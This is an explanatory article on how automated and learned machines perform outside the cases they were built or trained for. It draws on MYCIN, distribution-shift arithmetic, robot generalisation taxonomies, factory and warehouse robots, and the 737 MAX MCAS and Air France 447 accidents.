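# Can machines handle tasks they were not explicitly programmed for? How automation performs outside the cases it was built or trained on

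## What counts as a task a machine was not built for

Automation means giving a machine work that people would otherwise do, such as welding a car body, holding a chemical plant at a steady temperature or choosing an antibiotic. According to an old claim, such a machine works in the situations its designers foresaw and fails in the rest. For a long time this nearly described how machines were made, because a person had to write down every response in advance. Many machines now learn their behaviour from examples instead, so it is less clear what "foresaw" means for them. Testing the claim therefore requires some agreement on what makes a situation new and how to measure performance in it.

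### Where the claim comes from

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known early answer in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the same notes she pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. The engine could therefore handle new numbers, but a person had to supply the procedure for each new kind of problem.

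The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted Lovelace's sentence and gave two answers. The lighter one was that machines often surprised him, because nobody who writes a set of rules sees all their consequences at once. The more serious one was the idea of a learning machine. Instead of programming an adult mind, one might program something like a child's and then teach it, and the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's sentence fits such a machine badly, because nobody ordered its later behaviour in detail. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also agreed that it looked impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality. For example, a driver may have one rule for a red light and another for a green one, but a fault can show both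 together.

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It used a collection of rules, each of which specified an action to take when the facts of a case matched a pattern. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that when physicians used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising doctors, and as well as specialists in bacterial disease. He also described two cases outside its scope. If the user entered a bacterium identified after the program was complete, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". If the user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then, because the diarrhoea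 itself needs treatment and the program had no rule for it.

McCarthy called programs of this sort brittle, by which he meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that they usually do not recognise their own limits. The second half of the definition matters more for safety. A refusal costs the physician some time, whereas the cholera advice looks exactly like good advice. (McCarthy offered it as an illustration. No patient was involved, and MYCIN never went into routine use.)

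In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In a process plant, normal running might be automatic while start-up and emergencies are manual. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases with little practice, since skills decay while the machine does the routine work. Training only partly helps, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and operating procedures cannot cover every possibility. Plants therefore train operators to follow instructions but rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation. Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until correction no longer works, so she wanted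 automatic systems to fail obviously. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) still starts from her argument and adds that an unskilled supervisor would not know what to look for.

Bainbridge mostly assumed, rather than tested, the old claim that machines can handle only the cases their designers listed. A machine that could handle other cases would leave fewer tasks for its operator. Whether trained machines do handle such cases is an empirical question.

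### Programmed and learned systems

MYCIN was a programmed system, meaning that a person wrote down how it should respond to each situation. In a learned system, an algorithm instead fits the behaviour to examples or to the results of trial and error. Many machines combine the two, with a learned part that recognises objects and a programmed part that decides what to do about them.

This difference affects where to look for the limits of a machine's design. People can read the rules of a programmed system, although the cholera case shows how easily a reader might miss what the rules leave out. The limits of a learned system depend on its training distribution, which is the range of situations its examples came from and how often each occurred. A situation that is absent from that range, or very rare in it, is out-of-distribution, and any difference between the situations in training and those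 in use is a distribution shift. Some makers also state in writing where their machine should work, as driverless-taxi companies do in an operational design domain, but this is only what the makers intend, and the training data may cover more or less.

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not among the training examples. A photograph of a cup that the system has never processed is a new case, but if the training set contained ten thousand similar cups in similar light, the photograph lies well within the training distribution. Learned systems routinely generalise in this sense, so a challenge to the old claim needs evidence that they can do something harder.

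### Kinds of novelty

How much harder depends on what has changed. Robotics offers the most careful sorting of the possibilities, because a robot can fail in its seeing, in its grasp of the instruction or in its movements. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and ask what happens when one thing about it changes. The object of study is a policy, the function that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Here the policy takes in camera images and a written instruction. The definitions follow from those inputs and outputs:

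- A change is visual if the distribution of the first camera images differs from that of the base task.
- It is semantic if the written instruction differs.
- It is behavioural if an expert policy, one that succeeds at the task, would have to move differently.

A single change can be of more than one type, which gives seven possible combinations. Gao and colleagues divide these into 22 finer axes of change, and they tested 14 of the axes in more than 1,600 robot trials. The table shows where some everyday kinds of novelty fit in their scheme.

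| What is new | Example | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Different lighting or table colour | Visual |
| Wording | "Pick up carrot" for "pick up the carrot" | Semantic |
| Hidden physical property | An object that looks the same but weighs more | Behavioural |
| Position | The carrot lies somewhere else | Visual and behavioural |
| Body | A different arm or gripper | Visual and behavioural |
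| Task with a known object | "Rotate bottle" after "pick bottle" | Semantic and behavioural |
| Object | A zucchini in place of the carrot | All three |

The behavioural column matters most. When only the table's colour changes, the old movements still work, and a policy succeeds if it ignores the change. But the gripper will miss a carrot that has moved if it repeats those movements. A new body, or embodiment, is harder still. Its reach, weight and sensors may all differ, so a movement that worked on one arm may be impossible on another.

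A new place, such as a kitchen the robot has never entered, has no row of its own because it changes the surfaces, clutter, counter heights and objects all at once, and Gao and colleagues consider only changes of roughly one thing at a time. They also exclude changes specific to long tasks, such as putting known steps into a new order. This leaves out much of what people mean when they ask whether a machine can do something new. For example, a robot that has learned to open a drawer and, separately, to pick up a cup might then be told to put the cup in the drawer. Succeeding by combining separately learned parts is called compositional generalisation.

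Researchers often describe results on new cases as zero-shot, meaning that the system had no data or tuning for the thing under test. The term is informative only if they also say what was new. A robot tested zero-shot in a new kitchen may already have thousands of recordings of the task, and one tested zero-shot on a new object may have trained for months in the same laboratory.

In their taxonomy, Gao and colleagues measure change from the base task, partly because it is hard to say what is new relative to a very large dataset. But a blue tablecloth that is new relative to the base task may have appeared in the training data many times. If so, a policy that copes with it has shown useful robustness to the change but has not gone beyond its training data.

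### Error under two distributions

A little notation makes the comparison between training and use exact. Let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution, the range of situations the machine meets in use. A situation x has probability p(x) under P and q(x) under Q. Let loss(x) be the cost of the machine's answer in situation x, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error is the average loss, with each situation counted as often as it occurs:

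err(P) = Σ p(x) · loss(x)

err(Q) = Σ q(x) · loss(x)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gap:

err(Q) − err(P) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] · loss(x)

The gap is large when Q puts more weight than P on situations the machine handles badly. The machine is the same in both lines. These formulas assume that the right answer to a given x does not change. If a factory changes which scratches count as defects, loss(x) changes too, and the machine can fail on parts that look just like earlier ones.

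Developers usually hold back some of their examples from training and test on those. This estimates err(P). It is tempting to convert the result into an estimate of err(Q) by giving more weight to the examples that will be common in use, and the algebra allows it up to a point:

err(Q) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · loss(x)

The two p(x) terms cancel, so the equation is exact as long as p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is.

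Suppose a camera system trains on pictures that are 90% daylight, 10% dusk and 0% night, but in use the mix is 50% daylight, 30% dusk and 20% night. If it makes errors on 2% of daylight pictures and 10% of dusk ones, err(P) is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. Adjusting for the conditions of use means weighting each daylight picture by 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and each dusk picture by 0.3/0.1, or 3. Daylight and dusk together then contribute 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4 percentage points of error. The weight for night would be 0.2/0, which is undefined, and there are no night pictures to apply it to. Night could add between 0 and 20 points, so the error in use is between 4% and 24%, and training on more daylight and dusk pictures would not narrow that range.

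Reweighting the examples during training has the same limit. It can increase the influence of dusk pictures on the fit, but it can't make up for a training set with no night pictures. Weighting also becomes unreliable well before p(x) reaches zero. If only one training picture in a thousand showed dusk, each dusk picture would carry a weight of 300, and a test on a thousand pictures would depend mostly on one of them.

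So what the system does at night depends on whether somebody adds night pictures to its examples or the system's design carries over what it learned by day.

### A network that copies only even numbers

A toy problem from cognitive psychology illustrates both routes. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) argues against a family of neural-network models of the human mind. It uses the task of copying a binary number, which people find trivial and those networks get wrong. Every number in the training set is even, so it ends in 0. The test is an odd number, 11111. The adults Marcus asked answered 11111, though he describes the testing as informal and doesn't say how many people he asked.

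Marcus's *Relations between Variables* reports a shorter version with four digits. A network trained on numbers ending in 0 generally answered 1110 to the input 1111, copying the first three digits correctly but getting the last one wrong.

The reason lies in what the last output unit receives during training. In the simplest possible network, with no layer between input and output, that unit computes a weighted sum of the four input digits:

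y₄ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

After each example, the training algorithm compares y₄ with the correct last digit, the target t₄, and adjusts each weight by a small step:

change in wᵢ = (step size) · (t₄ − y₄) · xᵢ

Every training number is even, so t₄ is always 0. Over the whole training set, the adjustments push w₁, w₂ and w₃ towards 0, because the target stays at 0 while the first three digits vary. The fourth weight should become 1, but x₄ is also 0 in every example. Since the step for w₄ is a multiple of x₄, w₄ keeps its small random starting value. Given 1111, the unit adds up three weights near 0 and one untrained weight, and returns something close to 0.

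The other three output units learn to copy, but this does not help the fourth, because t₁, t₂ and t₃ do not appear in the formula. Marcus's own networks had a middle layer through which the output units can influence one another a little, but he argues that this influence is too weak to transfer the copying rule to the fourth. He also makes clear that the algorithm has made no mistake, because no training example ends in 1 and "always answer 0" fits them all perfectly.

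Adding odd numbers to the training set fixes this. In the one-layer network, adding just 0001 to the full set of even numbers is enough. Its x₄ and last target digit are both 1, so the step for w₄ is no longer zero, and repeated presentation drives the weight up to 1. However, the added numbers must be examples of the right task. In a further experiment, Marcus gave a network an extra input that switched it between copying the digits and inverting them, which turns each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all sixteen numbers but to copy only the even ones. The network still failed to copy 1111, even though the input for the last digit had taken both values many times during training.

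Adding the odd numbers to the training data raises the network's score because they are now inside the training distribution, but it doesn't make the network better at going beyond its data. François Chollet later proposed a measure of intelligence that separates a higher score from this ability to generalize.

In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) changed the design instead. Their plain one-layer network reproduced the failure, with a mean squared error of about 0.000008 on the even numbers and 0.99 on the odd ones. Four altered versions got the odd numbers almost perfectly right with no new data. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to each digit in turn, so whatever it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Another version swapped the codes for 0 and 1 before training, which Mitchell and colleagues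 dismiss as a hack that works only because a single digit was constant.

They found the same pattern in a more natural task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but a standard model's accuracy on contradictions fell from 85.9% to 78.1% when they reversed the order of the sentences. The accuracy of a version with the symmetry built in fell from 85.7% to 85.2%.

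This complicates the old claim but does not refute it. The designers of the convolutional network did not foresee the number 1111, but they assumed that all digits should be treated the same way, and that assumption happened to be true. If the hidden rule had been "copy the first digits and always end in 0", the plain network would have been right and the convolutional one wrong. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the problem, stated generally, has no unique solution. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) argues that the people in the comparison find the task easy because the match between input and output positions is obvious to them, and that one can invent tasks where no such match exists.

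People do not extend every rule freely either, and on one task their learning looks rather like the network's. Marcus cites an experiment in which volunteers pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The volunteers adjusted their aim at those locations, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance from them.

### What a single average hides

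The copying network's score depends on whether we count whole numbers or digits. It copies every even number correctly, but only eight of the sixteen four-digit numbers overall, a success rate of 50%. Counted by digit, it gets 56 of 64 right, or 87.5%. Reports on robots use two similar measures. The success rate is the share of trials the robot completes in full, and task progress is the average share of a task's steps it completes. A robot that always fails at the last step can have high task progress and a success rate of zero.

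Even with the measure fixed, an average over familiar and unfamiliar cases depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose a machine succeeds on 98% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the cases are unfamiliar, its overall success rate is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

and if 30% are unfamiliar it is

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 60% = 86.6%

The machine is the same in both lines. A developer who tests it with the first mixture will report a success rate of 96.1%, less than two points below the rate for familiar cases alone. A customer whose site has the second mixture will see 134 failures in a thousand attempts instead of 39, more than three times as many. In the first mixture, the 50 unfamiliar cases account for 20 of the 39 failures, and the other 950 cases account for 19.

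The separate success rates also can't be worked out from the average. A machine that succeeds on every familiar case but only 22% of unfamiliar ones also scores 96.1% with the first mixture. Distinguishing it from the first machine requires separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar cases, and enough trials of the unfamiliar ones. A hundred trials with the first mixture include only five unfamiliar cases, and a machine with a true success rate of 60% on such cases will get all five right about one time in thirteen.

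## Factory arms and the 737 MAX: programmed machines outside their design

The old claim fits the conventional industrial robot arm better than almost any other machine. Such an arm repeats movements a person has stored in it, and engineers work hard to keep the parts it handles from varying.

### Teaching an arm

A technician teaches an arm by steering it with a handheld control box to each position the task requires. The controller stores each position as a pose, which for a typical arm is a list of six joint angles. The technician then adds speeds and commands such as "close the gripper". In production, the controller replays this program and calculates a smooth path from each pose to the next. Sensors in the joints measure the angles, and the motors correct any difference from the stored values, but nothing in this loop measures where the part is.

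The international standard ISO 9283 distinguishes an arm's accuracy from its repeatability. An engineer sends the arm to the same commanded point thirty times and measures where it arrives:

accuracy = distance from the commanded point to the average arrival point

repeatability = m + 3s

Here m is the mean distance of the points the arm reaches from their average position, and s is the standard deviation of those distances. An arm might repeat a position to within 0.05 mm but be accurate only to a millimetre or so, because a small error in the controller's model of the arm is magnified at the gripper. If a shoulder angle is wrong by 0.05°, a gripper 1.5 m away will be off by 1,500 mm × sin 0.05°, or about 1.3 mm.

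Teaching cancels most of this error because the technician puts the gripper in the right place by eye, and the same faulty angle later brings it back there. The error returns when the controller has to calculate a position that nobody taught.

### A pin that misses by 2 mm

Suppose a factory arm has to push a 10.0 mm pin into a 10.1 mm hole, a clearance of 0.1 mm. If the pin is upright and the hole has no bevelled edge, the pin goes in only when its centre is within 0.05 mm of the hole's centre. The arm repeats its taught movement to within 0.02 mm, so it succeeds every time.

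If a part arrives 2 mm to the left, the pin comes down forty times further from the centre than the fit permits and lands partly on solid metal. The controller may stop the arm because the motors meet too much resistance, or the pin may damage the part first. If the next part is also 2 mm off, the arm will miss by 2 mm again, give or take 0.02 mm.

The usual remedy is a fixture, a set of clamps and locating pins that hold every part in the same position. If the fixture places the hole to within 0.02 mm, the fixture and the arm together contribute at most 0.04 mm of error, which is within the limit. But a fixture cannot correct for a hole that the supplier drilled in the wrong place, and a new part usually needs a new fixture.

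A camera can correct larger errors without a fixture. Software finds the part in the image, calculates how far it has moved and shifts the stored poses to match. It must also measure rotation, because a 1° turn shifts a hole that is 100 mm from the pivot by 1.7 mm. But the controller is now calculating positions it was never taught, so the arm's accuracy matters again, as do the camera's own errors. If these leave 0.2 mm of error, the pin still doesn't fit, even though the camera has removed nine-tenths of the original error.

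Force sensing can deal with the remainder. The arm presses lightly and moves the pin in a widening spiral until the resistance drops and the pin slides in. With turns 0.1 mm apart, the pin's centre passes within 0.05 mm of the hole's centre somewhere along the way. The length of spiral needed to search a circle of radius r is roughly its area divided by the spacing:

length ≈ πr² / 0.1 mm

Searching the full 2 mm takes about 126 mm of movement, or 13 seconds at 10 mm per second. Searching the 0.2 mm that remains after the camera's correction takes 1.3 mm of movement, or a little over a tenth of a second. This is one reason to use a camera and a force sensor together.

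All of these remedies let the arm handle a wider range of part positions. In each case an engineer had to foresee that the part might move, and roughly how far. If somebody loads a different part with its hole on the other side, the arm will spiral over solid metal.

### Boeing's fuselage robots and Tesla's Model 3 line

Large products are harder to keep in a fixed position. According to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, the company began planning in 2013 to automate more of the fuselage assembly for its 777 airliner. Guided robots would drill the holes for about 50,000 fasteners and install them, work that mechanics had traditionally done by hand. Boeing introduced the system in part of its Everett factory in 2015.

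Robots worked on the inside and outside of the fuselage panels, and their tools had to line up on either side of the metal skin. Market Realist's *Boeing Drops Robotic Assembly for 777 Fuselage* (2019), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Boeing's trouble synchronizing them. Mechanics had to correct the robots' errors, and costs rose.

In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing the robots with flex tracks, an automated drilling system it had already used on the 787. A flex track is a bendable rail that grips the fuselage with suction cups and carries a drill along it, so the drill keeps its place relative to the surface even if the section sits slightly differently. Mechanics then insert the fasteners by hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019). Boeing kept drilling automated, since it needs a tool on only one side of the skin, and gave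 people the fastening, which had required two machines to coordinate.

The robots were doing the job Boeing had planned for them, on the planned aircraft, but they had trouble with variation within that job. This is a smaller departure from their programming than a machine would need to fail under the old claim.

Tesla had made a similar retreat a year earlier. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had presented robot-built cars as an advantage over older carmakers, but in spring 2018 the company was making about 2,000 Model 3 cars a week against a target of 5,000, according to a Quartz article archived in the AI Incident Database. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk blamed "excessive automation" and called it his own mistake. BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* quotes him describing a "crazy, complex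 network of conveyor belts" that did not work. Tesla removed it and gave more work to people.

Musk gave a more specific example on an earnings call that May. Tesla had built a robot to pick up fluffy fibreglass mats and lay them on top of the battery pack. A soft mat folds differently each time, so the place to grip it keeps changing. Musk said human hands were far better at the job. Tesla later found the mats made no difference to the noise in the car and dropped them from the design.

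IMD's *Tesla's problem*, a business-school commentary, concludes that Tesla overlooked people's ability to adapt when it pursued full automation. The trouble with the mats supports that conclusion. But Musk was explaining a missed target, and Tesla was also trying to mass-produce a car for the first time, so we can't tell from his remarks how much of the shortfall the robots caused.

### Five million industrial robots

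These two setbacks did not slow the spread of industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that 5 million were operating in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, with 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029.

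The totals suggest that much useful work varies little or can be arranged to vary little. They are weaker evidence about programming, because they combine arms that replay stored poses with arms that have cameras or learned software. The federation lists artificial intelligence and better sensing among its reasons for expecting further growth.

For a factory with a steady product, adapting the surroundings to suit a machine is often cheaper than building a machine that can adapt. A carmaker that welds the same door thousands of times can spread the cost of a fixture over all of them. This saving can disappear when products change often or when nobody can control how the parts arrive.

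### A learned robot with one fixed task

Humanoid robots are supposed to need less of this preparation because they are shaped roughly like the workers the factory was designed for, but they are still rare. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports federation figures of about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many of the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to improve AI models.

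BMW ran one of the best-documented trials at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, using Figure 02, a robot from the American company Figure AI. According to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026), over ten months Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. It took parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, where conventional six-axis robots welded them.

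Early descriptions of the trial conflicted. Figure AI's chief executive wrote in February 2025 that a "fleet of robots" was performing end-to-end operations. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot worked at the plant at any time, and that it was practising outside production hours. BMW planned to use one robot for one task in live production.

According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot had to load three parts per cycle, each to within 5 mm. Each cycle could take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. Figure AI aimed for all three parts to be in place in more than 99% of cycles, with no human intervention during a shift. Figure AI does not report the rates the robot achieved on either measure.

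The totals allow a rough check on the speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, and 1,250 hours are 4.5 million seconds, so the average was

4,500,000 s / 30,000 cycles = 150 s per cycle

This is well above 84 seconds, but the robot was not necessarily slow, because the operating hours may include time spent waiting for the line and the published totals are rounded. At 150 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so even a 99% success rate would mean two or three misplaced loads per shift. The robot could meet the target of zero interventions only if it or the line dealt with those loads without a person.

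BMW Group also states that Figure 02 trained its motion sequences in a laboratory before performing them in the plant, and that the company chose the body shop because so much of the work there was already automated. Because of the trial, BMW added barriers and partitions to its safety plans and improved the hall's 5G coverage. The robot had learned its movements, but it repeated one task with known parts in a place people had prepared for it. The trial is evidence that a humanoid can keep up a repetitive job for months, but it provides little evidence about how one would handle new tasks.

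The work in BMW's next project will vary somewhat more. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka says the newer Figure 03 will take unsorted components from large containers and arrange them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. Figure's home trials take place in much less controlled surroundings.

### How MCAS worked

A programmed factory machine can usually stop when it receives an unexpected input, but the software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes kept acting.

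The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was high, the engines generated extra lift that made the nose easier to pull up. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when this angle becomes too great, and certification rules require the pilot to feel increasing resistance as the plane approaches a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to restore that resistance by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

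Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) set out the logic in its final report on Lion Air flight 610. In simplified form, it was:

- MCAS acts if the autopilot is off, the wing flaps are up and the angle of attack from one sensor is above a threshold.
- It moves the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27° per second, by up to 2.5° at low speed. A full movement takes a little over nine seconds.
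- The pilot can interrupt and reverse the movement with a trim switch on the control column.
- If the measured angle is still too high five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Repeating the nose-down movement makes some sense when the reading is correct, because an angle that is still too high needs more correction. But if the sensor is stuck at a high value, the reading never falls enough for MCAS to stop. If the pilot reverses only 2.0° of each 2.5° movement, the stabiliser ends every cycle another 0.5° nose-down.

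### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Its left angle-of-attack sensor was a second-hand unit that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read 21° higher than the right one. The stall warning started shaking the captain's control column as the aircraft lifted off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

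A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. They cut power to the stabiliser motor with a pair of switches, adjusted the stabiliser with a handwheel and landed safely. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots responding in roughly this way. Its engineers assumed that a crew would notice the unwanted movement, trim against it straight away and, if it continued, follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Indonesian investigators found that this assumption agreed with industry guidelines but was wrong, and that it was partly why dependence on a single sensor had met the certification requirements. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

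The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by reproducing the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the false sensor reading that might cause it. The test pilots therefore did not have to cope with the shaking column and the warnings about disagreeing speeds and altitudes that both accident crews faced. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the roughly four seconds assumed in the guidelines, and had judged the result catastrophic.

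After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded airlines of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, indicating an angle of 74.5° while the right one showed 15.3°. MCAS had no rule for rejecting an impossible value such as 74.5°. After it pushed the nose down a second time, the crew cut the power to the motor, as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast, with the stabiliser so far out of position, that they could not turn the handwheel against the force of the air. The flight data indicate that they switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

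Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause. The American investigators agreed about MCAS but said the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including the high engine power they kept throughout. They also thought the sensor failed because it hit something, probably a bird, whereas the Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault. Neither dispute changes the fact that the software followed its written logic correctly on both flights, using a false sensor reading.

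### Air France 447

An autopilot with a rule for bad data can still leave people in serious danger. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The flight computers detected that the airspeed readings were inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

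According to the French investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), one of the two pilots in the cockpit then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The probes were working again within about a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, and the pilot kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

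The BEA found that neither of these pilots had been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. This is close to Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves the operator with the hardest cases and little practice. But the BEA also studied thirteen earlier episodes in which similar aircraft lost their airspeed data while cruising, and all of those crews flew on safely.

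The stall warning depended on the angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, a speed at which an airliner is normally on the ground. Flight 447 was falling so steeply that its measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the plane was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured airspeed rose and the warning came back.

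### Are these just design errors?

One objection to the old claim is that these failures came from bad design, which better engineers would have avoided, and not from programming itself. For MCAS this is largely right. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, in a message the House committee later published. So someone had foreseen the problem, but the designers didn't provide for it.

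The repair was also ordinary programming. The version the US regulator approved in November 2020 compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. The sensor comparison would have disabled MCAS on both accident flights, where the sensors differed by 21° and 59°.

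The rule that compares the two sensor readings also counts against the strictest version of the old claim, that a machine can handle only the situations its programmers listed. The rule works for a miscalibrated sensor, a bird strike or a cause nobody has thought of, as long as the two readings end up far apart. Programmers do not need to list every situation if they can write a rule about something many situations have in common.

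But a check for disagreement between sensors relies on them rarely failing in the same way at the same time. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, in the south of France, during a test flight with seven people on board. Water had entered two of its three angle-of-attack sensors and frozen, and both had stuck at nearly the same angle. Because the two faulty readings agreed, the computers rejected the correct third one. The stall protection did not activate when the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to test it. The 60-knot rule on flight 447 was likewise sensible for nearly every flight but wrong for a deep stall.

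One can call these design errors too, but that label fits any failure of a programmed machine once somebody has explained it, so the objection doesn't distinguish one failure from another. It matters more whether the designers can find the missing cases before they occur, and what the machine does if they can't. When a factory arm stops, the plant loses a few minutes of production, but when an autopilot disconnects, the crew still has to handle the problem.

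## Warehouse robots picking items they have never handled

Fixtures suit a factory with a steady product, but an online retailer's stock changes every day. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single Amazon warehouse holds more than a million different products, with new ones arriving all the time. Technicians could not teach a robot arm where to hold each one, and the warehouse's records give only approximate sizes and weights, so the robot has to work out its grip from camera images.

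### How a robot chooses where to grip

Amazon's Robin arms lift parcels one at a time from a heap on a conveyor belt and place them on small mobile robots, which carry them off for sorting. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, describe the software. Details differ between robots, but the usual cycle is:

1. A neural network separates the camera image into segments, one for each item or visible surface.
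2. For each segment, the software proposes several picks. A pick specifies where to touch the item, at what angle, and with which suction cups or fingers.
3. A learned predictor estimates each pick's chance of success.
4. The software ranks the picks and goes down the list until it finds one the arm can reach without hitting anything.
5. The arm carries out that pick, and sensors check whether it is holding the item.
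6. If the pick failed, the robot tries again. After repeated failures, or if no pick is reachable, the item goes to a person.

Robin has eight suction cups that it can switch on separately. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) explains how the robot proposes picks. Most parcels have rectangular faces, so the software fits the largest possible ellipse into each segment and looks up stored cup positions for an ellipse of that size. This is fast, but occasionally every stored pick fails the later checks even though a workable pick exists.

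The predictor is a set of decision trees fitted to about 395,000 past picks, including nearly 60,000 failures. Its inputs include the parcel's height, how flat its surface is, how many cups touch it and how squarely they meet it. Li and colleagues suspect that a flatter surface gives the cups a better seal, and that a taller parcel has more momentum and so pulls harder on them.

Before they had this predictor, Amazon's engineers ranked parcels by hand-written rules, such as taking the largest or the highest first. Each rule had exceptions, since a large parcel may lie under a small one and the highest may be mostly buried. Writing more rules to cover all the exceptions soon became unmanageable.

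### Why an unseen product can be a familiar case

None of these measurements identifies the product. When a new toaster goes on sale, the predictor receives the height and flatness of its box, and it has already been trained on thousands of similar boxes. Robin has an easy version of the problem because people have already packed the items into familiar boxes or bags, which hide most of what is new about them. However, its cameras can't measure the weight inside.

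In *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2017) assumed that the shape and material of a small patch of surface are enough to tell whether a gripper will hold there. People who had worked with the gripper marked good and bad areas on only 1,837 images of cluttered bins, and a network learned from part of this set to score every pixel. On the images kept out of training, the network's top suggestion for suction fell in an area marked as good 92.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% for a hand-written rule that looked for flat surfaces. For a two-finger grip, the network reached 96.7% and the rule 92.5%. These figures measure agreement with the people's markings, not how often a real pick would have worked.

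Robin's results also suggest that geometry matters more than appearance. Li and colleagues trained a second network on colour images alone. Given one successful and one failed pick near the centre of a parcel, it ranked the successful one higher 57% of the time, compared with about 76% for the decision trees and 50% for chance. A later Amazon model, described in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), combines colour images with depth and the location of the pick.

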